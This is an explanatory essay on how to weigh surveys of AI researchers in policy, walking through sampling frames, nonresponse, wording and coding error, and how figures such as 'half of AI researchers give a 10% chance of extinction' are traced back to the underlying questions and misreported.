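# How much weight surveys of AI professionals should carry in AI policy

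## Surveys of AI professionals and the ways a survey can be wrong

A survey of AI professionals is a questionnaire for people who build, study, govern or professionally use artificial intelligence. Researchers have run such surveys since at least 2009. Most include questions about when machines will match human abilities and how much good or harm will follow, and the answers reach people well outside the field. In November 2026, for example, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models. An official who sees such a figure in a briefing has to decide how much weight to give it.

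Two survey results show why that is hard. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that half of the AI researchers who answered one survey put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or more. In another survey, only 3% of researchers named existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival, as their greatest worry. Karanam concluded from those replies, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that fears of extinction are a small part of the field's concerns.

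The 5% result comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. The journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), appeared two years later. The 3% comes from a University College London (UCL) team's survey, described in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Neither figure is a mistake. ESPAI asked for a probability, while the UCL survey asked for a single greatest worry. The teams also invited different people, had different response rates and handled the replies differently, so judging either figure requires examining each of these steps.

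### From a population to a percentage

Any survey figure is the last item in a chain:

target population → sampling frame → people invited → people who answered → recorded answers → reported figure

Error can enter at every step of a survey. Survey methodologists use the term "total survey error" for the whole difference between the reported figure and the true figure for the population. The UCL survey is a good example because the team published a count for nearly every step.

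The target population of a survey is the whole group that its result should describe. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans hold that view. Its target population is adults living in the United States, and postal address lists cover nearly every home there. No such list of AI researchers exists, so O'Donovan and colleagues built one from 43,325 articles posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before formal publication. These articles had 165,226 distinct authors, who made up the sampling frame, the set of people who could be invited to take the survey. The frame leaves out an engineer who trains models at a company and never publishes, but it may well include a social scientist who writes about AI. AI Impacts used a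 narrower frame, made up of recent authors at five leading AI conferences and one journal. If the people outside a frame think differently from those inside it, the survey has a coverage error, and more replies will not correct it because the missing people are never invited.

Researchers choose whom to invite from the frame. In a probability sample, every member of the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The UCL team drew 99,516 names at random from its list, which gave each author about a 60% chance of being selected. A random draw never matches the frame exactly, and the difference due to chance is called sampling error. According to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts wrote to every author whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people, so this step added no sampling error.

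A convenience (or opt-in) sample is made up of people who are easy to reach or who choose to take part. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people. Most were authors at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, but the list also included about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of Field's LinkedIn connections, and AI safety researchers from a fellowship programme in Cambridge with which Field was affiliated. Most of the safety researchers who answered came through the fellowship. Nobody can work out what chance a given researcher had of appearing in the sample, and its mix of opinions depends partly on whom Field knew.

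The UCL team also describes its approach as "purposive, convenience sampling", although it drew nearly 100,000 names at random from a list. The description is fair, since the team picked the list because it was available, and the people on it then decided for themselves whether to reply.

The UCL survey by O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it. The analysis kept only completed questionnaires with the consent box ticked, which left 4,260. The response rate is therefore 7.6%, 5.3% or 4.3% of those invited, depending on whether it counts people who started, finished or were included in the analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. AI Impacts cites 4% when it compares the survey unfavourably with its own, ESPAI, which it puts at 15%. Counting finishers in both surveys gives about 14% for ESPAI and 5.3% for UCL, which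 is still a large gap but smaller than the one between 15% and 4%.

Nonresponse bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ, on the matter asked, from those who do not, so a low response rate does not by itself make a result wrong. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was among the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its survey. He declined after reading the questions, which he thought took the viewpoint of people who expect AI to end in disaster. If many sceptics did the same, the survey overstates concern. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

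Surveys can also suffer from measurement error, a gap between what a person thinks and what the form records. Two people who both tick "agree" under a statement about artificial general intelligence may have quite different machines in mind. Field tried to prevent this by defining the term as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. AI Impacts asked trial respondents to think aloud as they worked through its questionnaire, to find out where they misread questions.

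The last arrow, from recorded answers to a reported figure, gets the least attention. It covers processing (cleaning, sorting and coding the answers) and adjustment, chiefly weighting, which is counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches known facts about the population. The UCL figure depended heavily on processing. The question was open-ended, and 3,718 respondents typed an answer about what worried them most. A researcher sorted a tenth of the replies into 65 categories, and after discussion the team settled on 51 and coded the rest by hand, giving some replies two or three codes. "Existential risk" ended up with 3.4% of replies, or about 126 people. "Alignment and control", the worry that AI will not follow human values or stay under human control, was a separate category with 4.0%. Had the coders merged the two, the same replies could have produced a figure as high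 as 7.4%. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

Put together, the framework is a sum:

reported figure − true figure = coverage error + sampling error + nonresponse error + measurement error + processing and adjustment error

Each term can be positive or negative. In an invented example, 40% of all AI researchers favour some policy. The frame leaves out some less supportive researchers (+3 points), supporters reply more readily (+6), the wording puts some supporters off agreeing (−4), and chance in drawing the sample lowers the result slightly (−1). The survey reports 44%. The total error is only 4 points because the individual errors partly cancel, and two of them are at least that large. A better-worded question in the next round could therefore make the result less accurate, by removing the −4 that was offsetting other errors.

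### What a margin of error leaves out

Only one term in that sum has a standard formula, and it is the one that journalists usually print. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the reported share and n the number of answers. It means that if researchers repeated the same random draw many times, an interval of this width around each result would contain the frame's true share in about 95 draws out of 100. For a share near 50%, ESPAI's 2,778 answers give a margin of 1.9 percentage points and Field's 111 give 9.3. For the UCL figure of 3.4% on 3,718 replies the margin is 0.6 points.

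The formula uses only the share of respondents who gave a particular answer and the number of replies. It does not account for how many people were invited, how the question was worded, or how good the list was. It would give the same 0.6 points if the UCL team had collected the same 3,718 replies at a single conference.

The omission matters more as surveys grow. Suppose the true share holding some view is 45%, but flaws in the sampling frame, the response and the wording together raise the expected result to 50%. The table shows what happens to the stated 95% interval as the number of responses increases.

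| Number of answers | Margin of error | Chance that the interval contains the true 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 83% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 11% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | practically nil |

A larger sample reduces random error but not bias. With 100 answers, a biased survey's confidence interval is usually wide enough to include the true value anyway, but with 10,000 it is narrow and misses it. So "the largest survey of AI researchers", as both teams have described their own work, is a weaker recommendation than it sounds.

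The formula is for random samples, but AI Impacts invited everyone it could find to take ESPAI. Grace and colleagues explain that the band around their 2023 forecast is narrower because a larger sample gave them greater confidence about the average respondent's view, not because forecasts had converged. Applying the band to all AI researchers requires assuming that the people who replied resemble a random selection of those who did not.

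To keep its questionnaire short, ESPAI showed most questions to a random subset of respondents. Its question about human extinction had three versions, answered by 1,321, 661 and 655 people. The margin of error is meaningful here because chance alone decided who saw which version. For a share near 50%, it is about 2.7 points for the largest group and 3.8 for each of the others. A much wider gap between two versions suggests that the wording caused it.

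A margin of error is also useful as a minimum, since every other source of error adds to it. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 experts how widely the ability to build frontier AI will have spread by 2035. CFR reports that 54% expected the ability to reach dozens of states and other actors, and 46% expected it to stay with a few. Even if those 350 were a perfect random sample of some well-defined group, the margin would be 5.2 points, so the group could be evenly split.

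### The surveys and their basic facts

To begin judging a survey, readers need to know who ran it and paid for it, who was invited, when they answered, how many did, and out of how many. The table gives these facts for the main surveys in the debate. Besides ESPAI, UCL and Field, it lists a survey of 475 AAAI members and one by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, of 1,013 people whom Pew classed as AI experts. Both counts come from O'Donovan and colleagues. The last row covers a profession that uses AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* presents the views of 111 national security practitioners on AI in military, intelligence and cybersecurity work.

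| Survey | Organiser and funder | Who was invited | Fieldwork | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | AI Impacts; funded by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | About 20,000 authors from six AI publication venues | 5–24 October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| UCL (O'Donovan and colleagues) | University College London | 99,516 authors of AI-related papers on arXiv | 20 June–22 July 2024 | 4,260 analysed | 7.6% started; 4.3% analysed |
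| Field | Severin Field, Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship | 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors | Published 2025 | 111 | 10% |
| AAAI panel | AAAI | AAAI members | Published 2025 | 475 | – |
| Pew experts | Pew Research Center | People whom Pew classed as AI experts | Published 2025 | 1,013 | – |
| National security (Institute for Security and Technology) | Institute for Security and Technology, with the Future of Life Institute | National security practitioners | Project began October 2025; report September 2026 | 111 | – |

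The dashes are typical, because articles and citations tend to report how many people answered a survey but not how many were invited. Readers need both numbers to calculate a response rate. Anyone relying on one of those three surveys should first get the number invited from the organiser's own statement of methods.

The table includes sponsors because they make choices at every step, from the list of invitees to the wording of the questions, and because their name on an invitation can attract some people and put off others. O'Donovan and colleagues object that ESPAI comes from an organisation with a focus on existential risk. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in the *FAQ* that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder, and that much of it goes on paying respondents $50 each to reduce nonresponse bias. This is a reasonable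 answer on motive, but it does not settle whether a team that has thought hard about extinction will frame its questions as another team would. The same caution applies to the national security survey, since the Future of Life Institute published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

Fieldwork dates matter more here than in most subjects. In the 2022 round of ESPAI, respondents gave even odds that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. In the 2023 round, some fourteen months later, that year was 2047. The journal version of the 2023 results is dated October 2025, but respondents gave their answers in October 2023. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and described its results as "coming soon" in the *FAQ*, but they had not appeared by early December 2026, so the 2023 results are the most recent available from ESPAI.

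## Identifying what the survey is being used to show

The same survey can be strong evidence for one statement and almost worthless for another. Before checking any of its numbers, a reader should write down in one sentence what someone wants the survey to prove. With surveys of AI professionals, that sentence nearly always makes one of five claims:

| Claim | Invented example | Errors that matter most | Evidence that would suffice |
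|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: some practitioners hold a view | "Some AI researchers expect a catastrophe" | Measurement error, such as misread questions and careless answers | A few clear answers from people who certainly work in the field |
| Share: a given proportion of the profession holds it | "40% of AI researchers expect a catastrophe" | All of them, above all coverage error and nonresponse bias | A list that matches the profession named, and good reason to think that people who did not answer hold similar views |
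| Truth: the view is correct | "AI will probably cause a catastrophe" | All survey errors, plus mistakes that respondents share | A sound share, plus a record of being right on similar questions |
| Preference: practitioners want a policy | "AI researchers want a pause" | All survey errors, above all wording that leaves out costs | A sound share on a specific policy, plus a reason why this group's wishes should count |
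| Workplace report: practitioners see something happen in their jobs | "AI companies skip safety tests to meet deadlines" | Faulty memory, fear of reprisals, several people describing one event | A few first-hand accounts to show that it happens; a representative sample to show how often |

### Showing that a view exists

One sincere answer from someone who understood the question proves an existence claim. The response rate does not matter, because nothing the silent majority thinks can undo the view of the person who spoke. Small samples are also good at finding minority views. If a share p of a group holds a view, the chance that n randomly chosen members include at least one holder is

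chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one researcher in twenty holds a view, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including someone who holds it. Showing that nobody holds a view is much harder. If nobody in a random sample of 300 holds it, the true share could still be about 1%, and an opt-in sample is even weaker evidence because people who hold the view may not have responded.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace uses ESPAI to make an existence claim, that some people who work in AI worry about existential risk. She writes that people have often assumed or stated that nobody in the field does, which would give the public good reason to relax if it were true. She is right that the survey disproves this. In the 2022 round, 48% of the 559 people who answered the relevant question, or about 268 researchers, gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. The UCL survey also supports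 her claim, since about 126 respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry.

Careless answers are the main danger here. AI Impacts discarded some 2022 answers that were logically impossible, such as probabilities that fell as the deadline moved further into the future. If another 2% of the 559 answers came from people who misread the question, they would account for at most 11 of the 268 worried answers. But the same number of misreadings could explain every answer behind a claim that rested on only three of the 559.

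Grace's argument does not show how common the worry is, whether it is justified or what the worried researchers want done. A single worried insider would also be enough to refute the position it argues against. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated 10% to 20%. The survey adds evidence that people without a public platform share the worry. It also sets a minimum, because about 6% of the roughly 4,271 researchers AI Impacts contacted held the view even if everyone who did not answer would have put the chance at zero.

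### From a share to the truth

When Grace and colleagues write that concern about existential risk is "widely held within the AI research community", they are making a claim about how common the concern is, not just that some researchers have it. How much that claim assumes depends on the group it covers. That 48% of 559 respondents gave at least 10% is a simple count. The wider the group to which the 48% is applied, from the 4,271 people contacted to "AI researchers" in general, the more the nonresponse and coverage problems already described weaken the evidence for it.

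When a survey is used to show that a claim is true, its weight also depends on whether the respondents are competent to judge that claim. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that their predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes a blunter version of this doubt, that people who quote odds of extinction are offering "their gut feeling". Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 study that asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events), 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. A larger or better-drawn sample of any one group would not show which group was closest to the truth.

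Grace replies in the FAQ that policy always depends on guesses about the future, and that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever has to decide. That seems like a good reason to look into a risk, but it does not show that a risk with a median estimate of 5% has a 5% probability. Grace herself recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates that call for more careful analysis. The accuracy of AI researchers' past forecasts is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

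A report on a survey can present the respondents' opinions as fact. In June 2026 the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) opened by saying that AI "is a severe threat to national security", finance and information technology, "according to a study". The study was a survey of 272 experts, so it can directly establish only that they judged the threat severe. The announcement also calls them AI risk experts, and people who choose to specialise in a danger probably take it more seriously than their colleagues do. They may still be right, but the case for that has to rest on their reasons and their record.

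### What practitioners want and what they see

Respondents' estimates of a risk don't establish what they want done about it. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. This doesn't show that most researchers want AI to slow down, though a campaigner might cite it that way. In the same round, AI Impacts asked a question much closer to that point: what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. Some 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. Many respondents evidently see a real chance of disaster and still do not want to slow down.

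Even that question is an imperfect guide to policy. Respondents had to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the common objection that rivals would carry on during a slowdown. They were also asked what would make them optimistic, not what a government should do. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Three years of events may explain the difference from the earlier result, but so may the different question and the different respondents.

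A preference claim also needs a reason why this group's wishes should count. If the reason is that researchers know what a policy would do, the claim depends on their competence, as a truth claim does. If the reason is that the policy affects them, it affects many other people too, and weighing their wishes against each other is part of the policy decision. Respondents' self-interest can also matter. In 2022, 69% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and some of them presumably stood to gain from any extra funding.

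Practitioners are more reliable when they describe their own work. AI Impacts asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest and whether it had advanced faster in the first or second half of their time there. In 2023, 60% said the second half and 17% the first. Few people are better placed to judge, and Grace and colleagues infer that progress sped up over the respondents' careers. But the survey went only to people with recent papers at leading venues, so it missed researchers who left the field because their area stalled, which may tilt the result towards acceleration. The number of reports can also differ from the number of events. If thirty engineers mention a skipped safety test, they could be describing thirty tests or one.

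### Tracing "half of AI researchers" back to its question

Once the claim is clear, the next step is to find the survey question that produced the number. One of the best-known figures in the debate is that half of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance of human extinction. It goes back to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which Bloomberg, The Economist, Vox and The New York Times have all cited.

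AI Impacts started with everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference. It randomly set some aside for another team's survey and wrote to everyone else whose address it could find, about 4,271 people. Of these, 738 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire, and 559 answered the question that produced the figure. AI Impacts asked those 559 to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outdo human workers at every task, would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". 48% put at least 10% on "extremely bad", while 25% put 0% on it.

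| The quotation | What the survey recorded |
|---|---|
| "Half" | 48% of 559 answers, with a margin of error of about 4 points from chance alone |
| "of AI researchers" | Authors at two conferences whom AI Impacts could reach and who chose to reply |
| "give" | Gave, between June and August 2022 |
| "at least a 10% chance" | At least 10%, assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist |
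| "of human extinction" | Of an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction as the example |

Dropping the assumption that such machines will exist can move people out of the 48%. Suppose a researcher sees a 70% chance that anyone will ever build them, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they exist. The chance of an extremely bad outcome by that route is 0.7 × 10% = 7%. This researcher counts towards the 48% but does not believe what the quotation attributes to half the field.

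The step from "extremely bad" to "extinction" is harder to judge. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, explains that the wording had come to seem ambiguous, so she added two more explicit questions and put each to a random subset of respondents. The first asked 149 people for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or comparable disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, so no more than half of them gave 10% or higher. The second asked 162 people for the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

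The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. AI Impacts suggests that the odd result came from chance differences between the two groups, or from people finding a more specific story easier to believe. Both questions also covered futures in which humanity survives without power. Grace initially took the high answers as a sign that people had not simply been exaggerating lesser disasters. In the 2025 FAQ she is more careful, saying that it is unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction and that some written comments suggest the share is low.

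Critics can also make mistakes here, such as dismissing the 48% because only 149 people answered. That number is for one of the explicit extinction questions, which AI Impacts showed to only a random subset of respondents.

Some retellings kept far more of the original than others. In an NBC interview, transcribed in *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*, the anchor Lester Holt said that nearly half the researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". Holt left out only the assumption and the response rate. His guest, the technology critic Aza Raskin, then asked viewers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone. The comparison is persuasive because we trust aircraft engineers to know their own plane. The survey respondents were estimating the risk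 from machines nobody had built, so the analogy turns a claim about how many researchers hold a view into a claim that the view is true.

In one summary of Tegmark's *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), a TIME article, half of AI researchers "acknowledge" a probability of extinction of 10% or more. That verb presents their estimate as fact, as the plane comparison does. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, stays close to the source, keeping "extremely bad" and "respondents", but describes the respondents as 738 conference attendees. They were authors, and 559 of them answered the question.

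Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* made a different mistake with the 2023 results. It treated the median, which is only the middle answer, as a belief that researchers shared. The 2022 median was also 5%, but 48% of respondents gave 10% or more and 25% gave zero, so roughly a quarter gave an answer in between.

A sentence that the 2022 survey does support would be:

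> A 2022 survey contacted researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 17% responded. It asked about the long-run effects of AI that can outdo people at every task, assuming such AI is built. Of the 559 who answered that question, 48% gave at least a 10% chance that the effects would be extremely bad, such as human extinction.

The full statement of the result is long, and a briefing could drop the number 559 without much harm, but it should keep the response rate, the condition and the words "extremely bad". It should also mention that the share fell from 48% to 38% when AI Impacts repeated the question in 2023. The explicit questions about extinction or disempowerment gave shares between 41% and 51% that year, depending on the wording, so a speaker who wants to say "about half" has better support in the later survey, provided that "or disempowerment" stays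 in.

### How policy documents use expert opinion

Legislators often need to show only that some experts hold a view, not what share of them do. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess and limit catastrophic risks. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for an April hearing, describes the bill as guarding against "catastrophic possibilities about which experts have raised alarms". That description is accurate as long as some experts have raised alarms, which is easy to establish.

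By June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) was referring to "existential risks that many believe unfettered AI advancement poses". It supported this with open letters, including the 2023 call for a pause and a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that Hinton and the heads of several AI companies signed. To show that some prominent experts hold a view, a letter can be better evidence than an anonymous survey, since readers know who signed and exactly what they signed. But a letter can't show what share of experts agree, so it supports "many" at most.

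The same committee opened its analysis with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who wrote that their employers had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. That claim was partly a report on their own workplaces, and reports from a few insiders can be enough to justify an inquiry. The employees also warned about human extinction, but that is a forecast, and having worked at an AI company is a much weaker qualification for making one.

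Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, made a bolder use of expert opinion before a United States Senate forum on AI. Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. He claims in a heading that developers will probably soon build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. He supports this claim about AI partly with a claim about opinion, that "a growing number of AI researchers" think human-level AI increasingly likely within a decade, for which he cites no survey. In a field that is expanding quickly, the number of researchers holding almost any view will rise, even if their share does not. Comparing two rounds of the same survey could have tested the trend. In the ESPAI rounds published by then, from 2016 and 2022, the estimated year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance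 of arriving moved only from 2061 to 2059. The much earlier estimate of 2047 came from answers that AI Impacts had collected a month before the statement and had not yet published.

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, an October 2023 discussion paper labelled "Not a statement of government policy", makes the most careful use of surveys. It reports that surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave estimates of "a 50% likelihood of human level AI by 2040-2068". In context, the paper cites these estimates to show that opinions differ. It begins the same paragraph by saying that human-level AI is not inevitable, and in an earlier one it warns of small samples, poor survey design and selection bias.

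Quoted outside the paper, though, the same range would look like a forecast, and a deceptively narrow one. Its endpoints summarise whole surveys, and averaging hides how much individuals differ. The experts who were consulted for the paper gave dates from 2025 to 2070, and some said never. The range also depends on what counts as human-level AI. In 2016 AI Impacts got 2061 when it asked about machines doing every task, and 2136 when it asked about every occupation.

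## Checking who could have taken part

A survey describes only people who had some chance of being in it. For AI professionals, that chance usually depends on being on a list of authors or a membership roll, or on a colleague forwarding an email, so whole groups of practitioners cannot answer. The effect on a result depends on how large the excluded groups are and how differently they would have answered, and a reader can often roughly guess both without seeing any data.

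### How a missing group shifts a result

Let u be the share of the target population that the sampling frame leaves out. Let C be the percentage who hold some view among the people the frame covers, and N the percentage among those it leaves out. The true figure for the population is a weighted average of the two:

true figure = (1 − u) × C + u × N

A flawless survey of the frame would report C, so the error from coverage alone is

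coverage bias = C − true figure = u × (C − N)

The bias from an incomplete list equals the share of the field left out times the difference in average answers between the people on the list and those left out. A list that misses half the field causes no bias if the missing half holds the same views, and leaving out a group with unusual views causes little bias if the group is tiny.

In an invented example, the companies that build the most capable AI models employ 10,000 technical staff in total, 3,000 of whom published a paper at a major conference last year. A survey of conference authors can reach only those 3,000. Of them, 40% want compulsory outside testing of new models, compared with 25% of the other 7,000.

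coverage bias = 0.70 × (40 − 25) = 10.5 points

The survey reports 40% and the true share is 29.5%.

In practice nobody knows the 25%, but a reader who knows what share of staff the list missed can still work out how wrong the result might be. The 1,200 authors who want testing are 12% of all staff. If none of the 7,000 people left out agreed with them, the true share would be 12%, and if all of them did, it would be 82%. If the list had missed only 500 of the 10,000 staff, the range would be 38% to 43%, and the reader could stop worrying about coverage.

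The bias also depends on which population the claim is about. The 3,000 replies have no coverage error as evidence about staff who publish. The 10.5-point bias arises when somebody describes the respondents as "AI company insiders".

### Professions with a list and professions without one

Some professions already have a list that surveys can sample from. In the United Kingdom, doctors must be on the General Medical Council's register to practise, so a researcher with access to the register can draw a random sample in which almost every practising doctor has a chance of being chosen.

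Surveys of a profession without licences can sometimes be checked nearly as well if its members work in places that publish staff lists. Most scholars of international relations work in universities, and a project at the College of William & Mary in Virginia polls them regularly. *TRIP Snap Poll 22 Report* (Peterson, Powers and Tierney, 2025) presents one such poll. Because researchers can count this population, they can compare it with the people who reply. In one survey of American scholars, women made up 30% of respondents and 31% of the profession. Adjunct teachers, the least secure staff, were underrepresented, at 2% of respondents and nearly 7% of the profession.

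AI has no licence, no register and no agreed rule about who belongs to the field, and its practitioners work in universities, start-ups, banks, hospitals and ministries. Survey teams therefore look for them through published papers, which list names and often email addresses. For the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published at its six venues in 2022. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 1,607 of those addresses failed. That left 18,459 people who could have answered, or 85% of the list. If the unreachable 15% differed from the rest by as much as 20 points on some question, leaving them out would bias the result by only 3 points.

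The people who were never on the list are a bigger problem. The UCL team's list of arXiv authors had 165,226 names. If those names make up the whole field, ESPAI's list leaves out at least 87% of it. A 5-point difference between the answers of conference authors and the other arXiv authors would then make ESPAI's result wrong by more than 4 points, over twice its margin of error for a share near 50%.

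There is some evidence that the choice of conference does not matter much. AI Impacts surveyed authors from two venues in 2022 and from six in 2023. About 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at one of the original two, and Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. But all six venues are places where researchers go to publish. The comparison is no help with people who don't publish in such places, and there are several kinds of them:

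- Engineers at AI companies who train and run models but write no papers. They may know more than anyone about how fast systems are improving.
- Deployers, meaning people who put AI to work in a hospital, a bank or a government office. They see how systems fail in ordinary use.
- Auditors and evaluators, who test systems for a client or a regulator.
- Researchers outside the main conferences, such as those who publish mostly in medical or engineering journals.

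How much each omission matters depends on the question. Conference authors are a reasonable group to ask when AI will be able to write a research paper, but mostly the wrong group to ask whether hospitals check the AI tools they buy. Sampling frames also go out of date. ESPAI's 2023 list could not have included people who joined the field after 2022, so applying its results to the researchers of late 2026 leaves all of those people out.

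The difference in views, the other half of the formula, is harder to observe, but ESPAI's own respondents provide some clues. In all three rounds from 2016 to 2023, people whose first degree was from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those whose first degree was from North America. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk before the survey gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Seniority made little difference. A list with a different mix of countries, or one that drew in more people already interested in AI risk, would therefore have produced different forecasts from the same questionnaire.

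### Extinction risk in five groups

Estimates of the risk of human extinction vary more between groups than almost any other survey result in the field. The table shows five medians. The highest comes from attendees of a 2026 summit on existential security, a small gathering for leaders in the existential risk field. The others are the ESPAI median and the three medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament for superforecasters and experts.

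| Group | Number | What they estimated | When | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | 59 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | February 2026 | 25% |
| Authors at six AI venues (ESPAI) | 2,704 | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | October 2023 | 5% |
| Existential risk specialists in the tournament | 15 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2022 | 4.75% |
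| AI experts in the tournament | Under 59 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2022 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 88 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2022 | 0.38% |

The top median is about 66 times the bottom one. Some of that gap comes from differences in wording, time limit and date rather than in who answered. The summit question did not mention AI, so a respondent could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. It also counted permanent disempowerment, which the tournament question did not. ESPAI set no deadline and told people to assume that the machines would exist, and both choices should push its figure up.

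The tournament allows the cleanest comparison because all three of its groups answered the same question in the same year. The AI experts' median was about eight times that of the superforecasters. The real gap could be much smaller or much larger, since the 95% interval runs from 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and from 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters. Wording affected answers in an experiment on members of the public in the same tournament, but it cannot explain a difference between groups who read the same words.

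ESPAI helps to show how much of the other large gap, between 25% and 5%, comes from the wording of the questions and how much from who was surveyed. Its three explicit questions from 2023 referred, like the summit's, to extinction or permanent disempowerment, and their medians were 5% or 10%. Wording closer to the summit's therefore raises the authors' figure to 10% at most. The summit's figure is still at least two and a half times as high, and that difference must come from who was surveyed, the wider range of causes and the 28 months between the surveys.

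The choice of attendees probably explains much of the difference between the summit's estimates and ESPAI's. The lowest estimate at the summit was 5%, the same as the median answer in ESPAI. The organisers invited people because of their work on existential risk, and acknowledge in their write-up that such a group probably leans towards people who were already worried.

The summit attendees may still be right, since people who have spent years on a problem may have noticed something that others missed. In ESPAI, respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities. This could be because study raises people's estimates or because high estimates lead people to study, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two. The 25% is good evidence of what a small and influential community believes, but weak evidence of what AI professionals in general believe.

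The problem is harder to see in a mixed panel, where the result depends on how many people come from each group. In a hypothetical example, 30% of ordinary AI researchers and 90% of safety specialists put the risk at 10% or more. In a panel with equal numbers of each, 60% would give that answer. If specialists make up 2% of the field, the true share is about 31%. Anyone reading about a survey of "AI experts" should find out how many of them work on AI risk for a living.

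### Panels, interviews and invited experts

In many studies, the organisers invite people they know of, ask those people to suggest others, or post a form and see who fills it in, rather than starting from a list. Nobody then knows what share of the population had a chance to take part, so u in the formula is unknown. The people who come forward also tend to care about the subject. Such studies can still be useful for other purposes, as four recent ones show.

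The survey of 272 experts that the University of Queensland announced in June 2026 used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously over several rounds and give their reasons. Between rounds, the organisers send everyone a summary of the panel's answers and arguments, and each person may revise their answers. Anonymity keeps famous experts from swaying the rest, and the feedback lets people who misread a definition correct their answers.

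Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a panel in three rounds between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Panellists judged as many of the 24 risks as they felt qualified to. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years under existing practices.

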